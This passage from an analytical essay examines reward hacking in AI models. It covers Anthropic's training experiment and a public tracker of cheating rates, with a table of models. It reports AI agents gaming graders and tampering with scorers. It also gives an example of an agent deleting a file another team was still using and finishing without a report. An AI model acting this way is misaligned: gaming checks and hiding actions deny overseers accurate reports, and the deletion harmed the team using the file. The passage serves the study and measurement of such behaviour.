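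Anthropic studied reward hacking in the coding environments it uses to train its products. Researchers first taught a model about possible hacks through invented documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Its scores for misaligned behaviour started to rise on all six tests at about the point where it began hacking in more than 2% of attempts. As a baseline, the researchers also ran ordinary reinforcement learning in the same environments with hacking discouraged. The environments were realistic, but the documents had already told the model which hacks to try.

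Together these experiments make it plausible that a habit of exploiting graders carries over from small tasks to larger ones. None of them trained a model to fill gaps in its knowledge with invented answers and then tested whether it overstated its results on a long project. They trained models to exploit a visible or discoverable flaw in the scoring, whereas a model that makes up the name of a bridge's designer may not have detected any flaw.

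### A public measure of cheating

On 1 December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave on its tests. One test measures reward hacking. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The tracker covered 20 models at launch. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

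| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

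iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, gives the same figures for the top and bottom of the ranking. The gap between them is far too large to be noise. Small differences are another matter. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheats in one of them and never in the others scores 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is what a model would get by cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

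Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. It doesn't publish the test items, because the scores would become less reliable if the items ended up in training data. But without the items, outsiders have a harder time judging what each scenario tests.

The scenarios mainly test what an agent does. Faisal lists three kinds of violations: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In his example, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The missing report is a failure of honesty, but the deletion would be a violation even if the agent had described it fully. By the tracker's definition,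 a run apparently counts as cheating whether or not the agent admits it afterwards.

Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The published definition of reward hacking doesn't cover a model that makes up a fact to answer a question, so GPT-6.2 Astra could keep its 0.8% reward hacking rate and still name the wrong engineer for the footbridge every time. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which compares wrong answers with admissions of ignorance, comes closer to measuring this kind of error.
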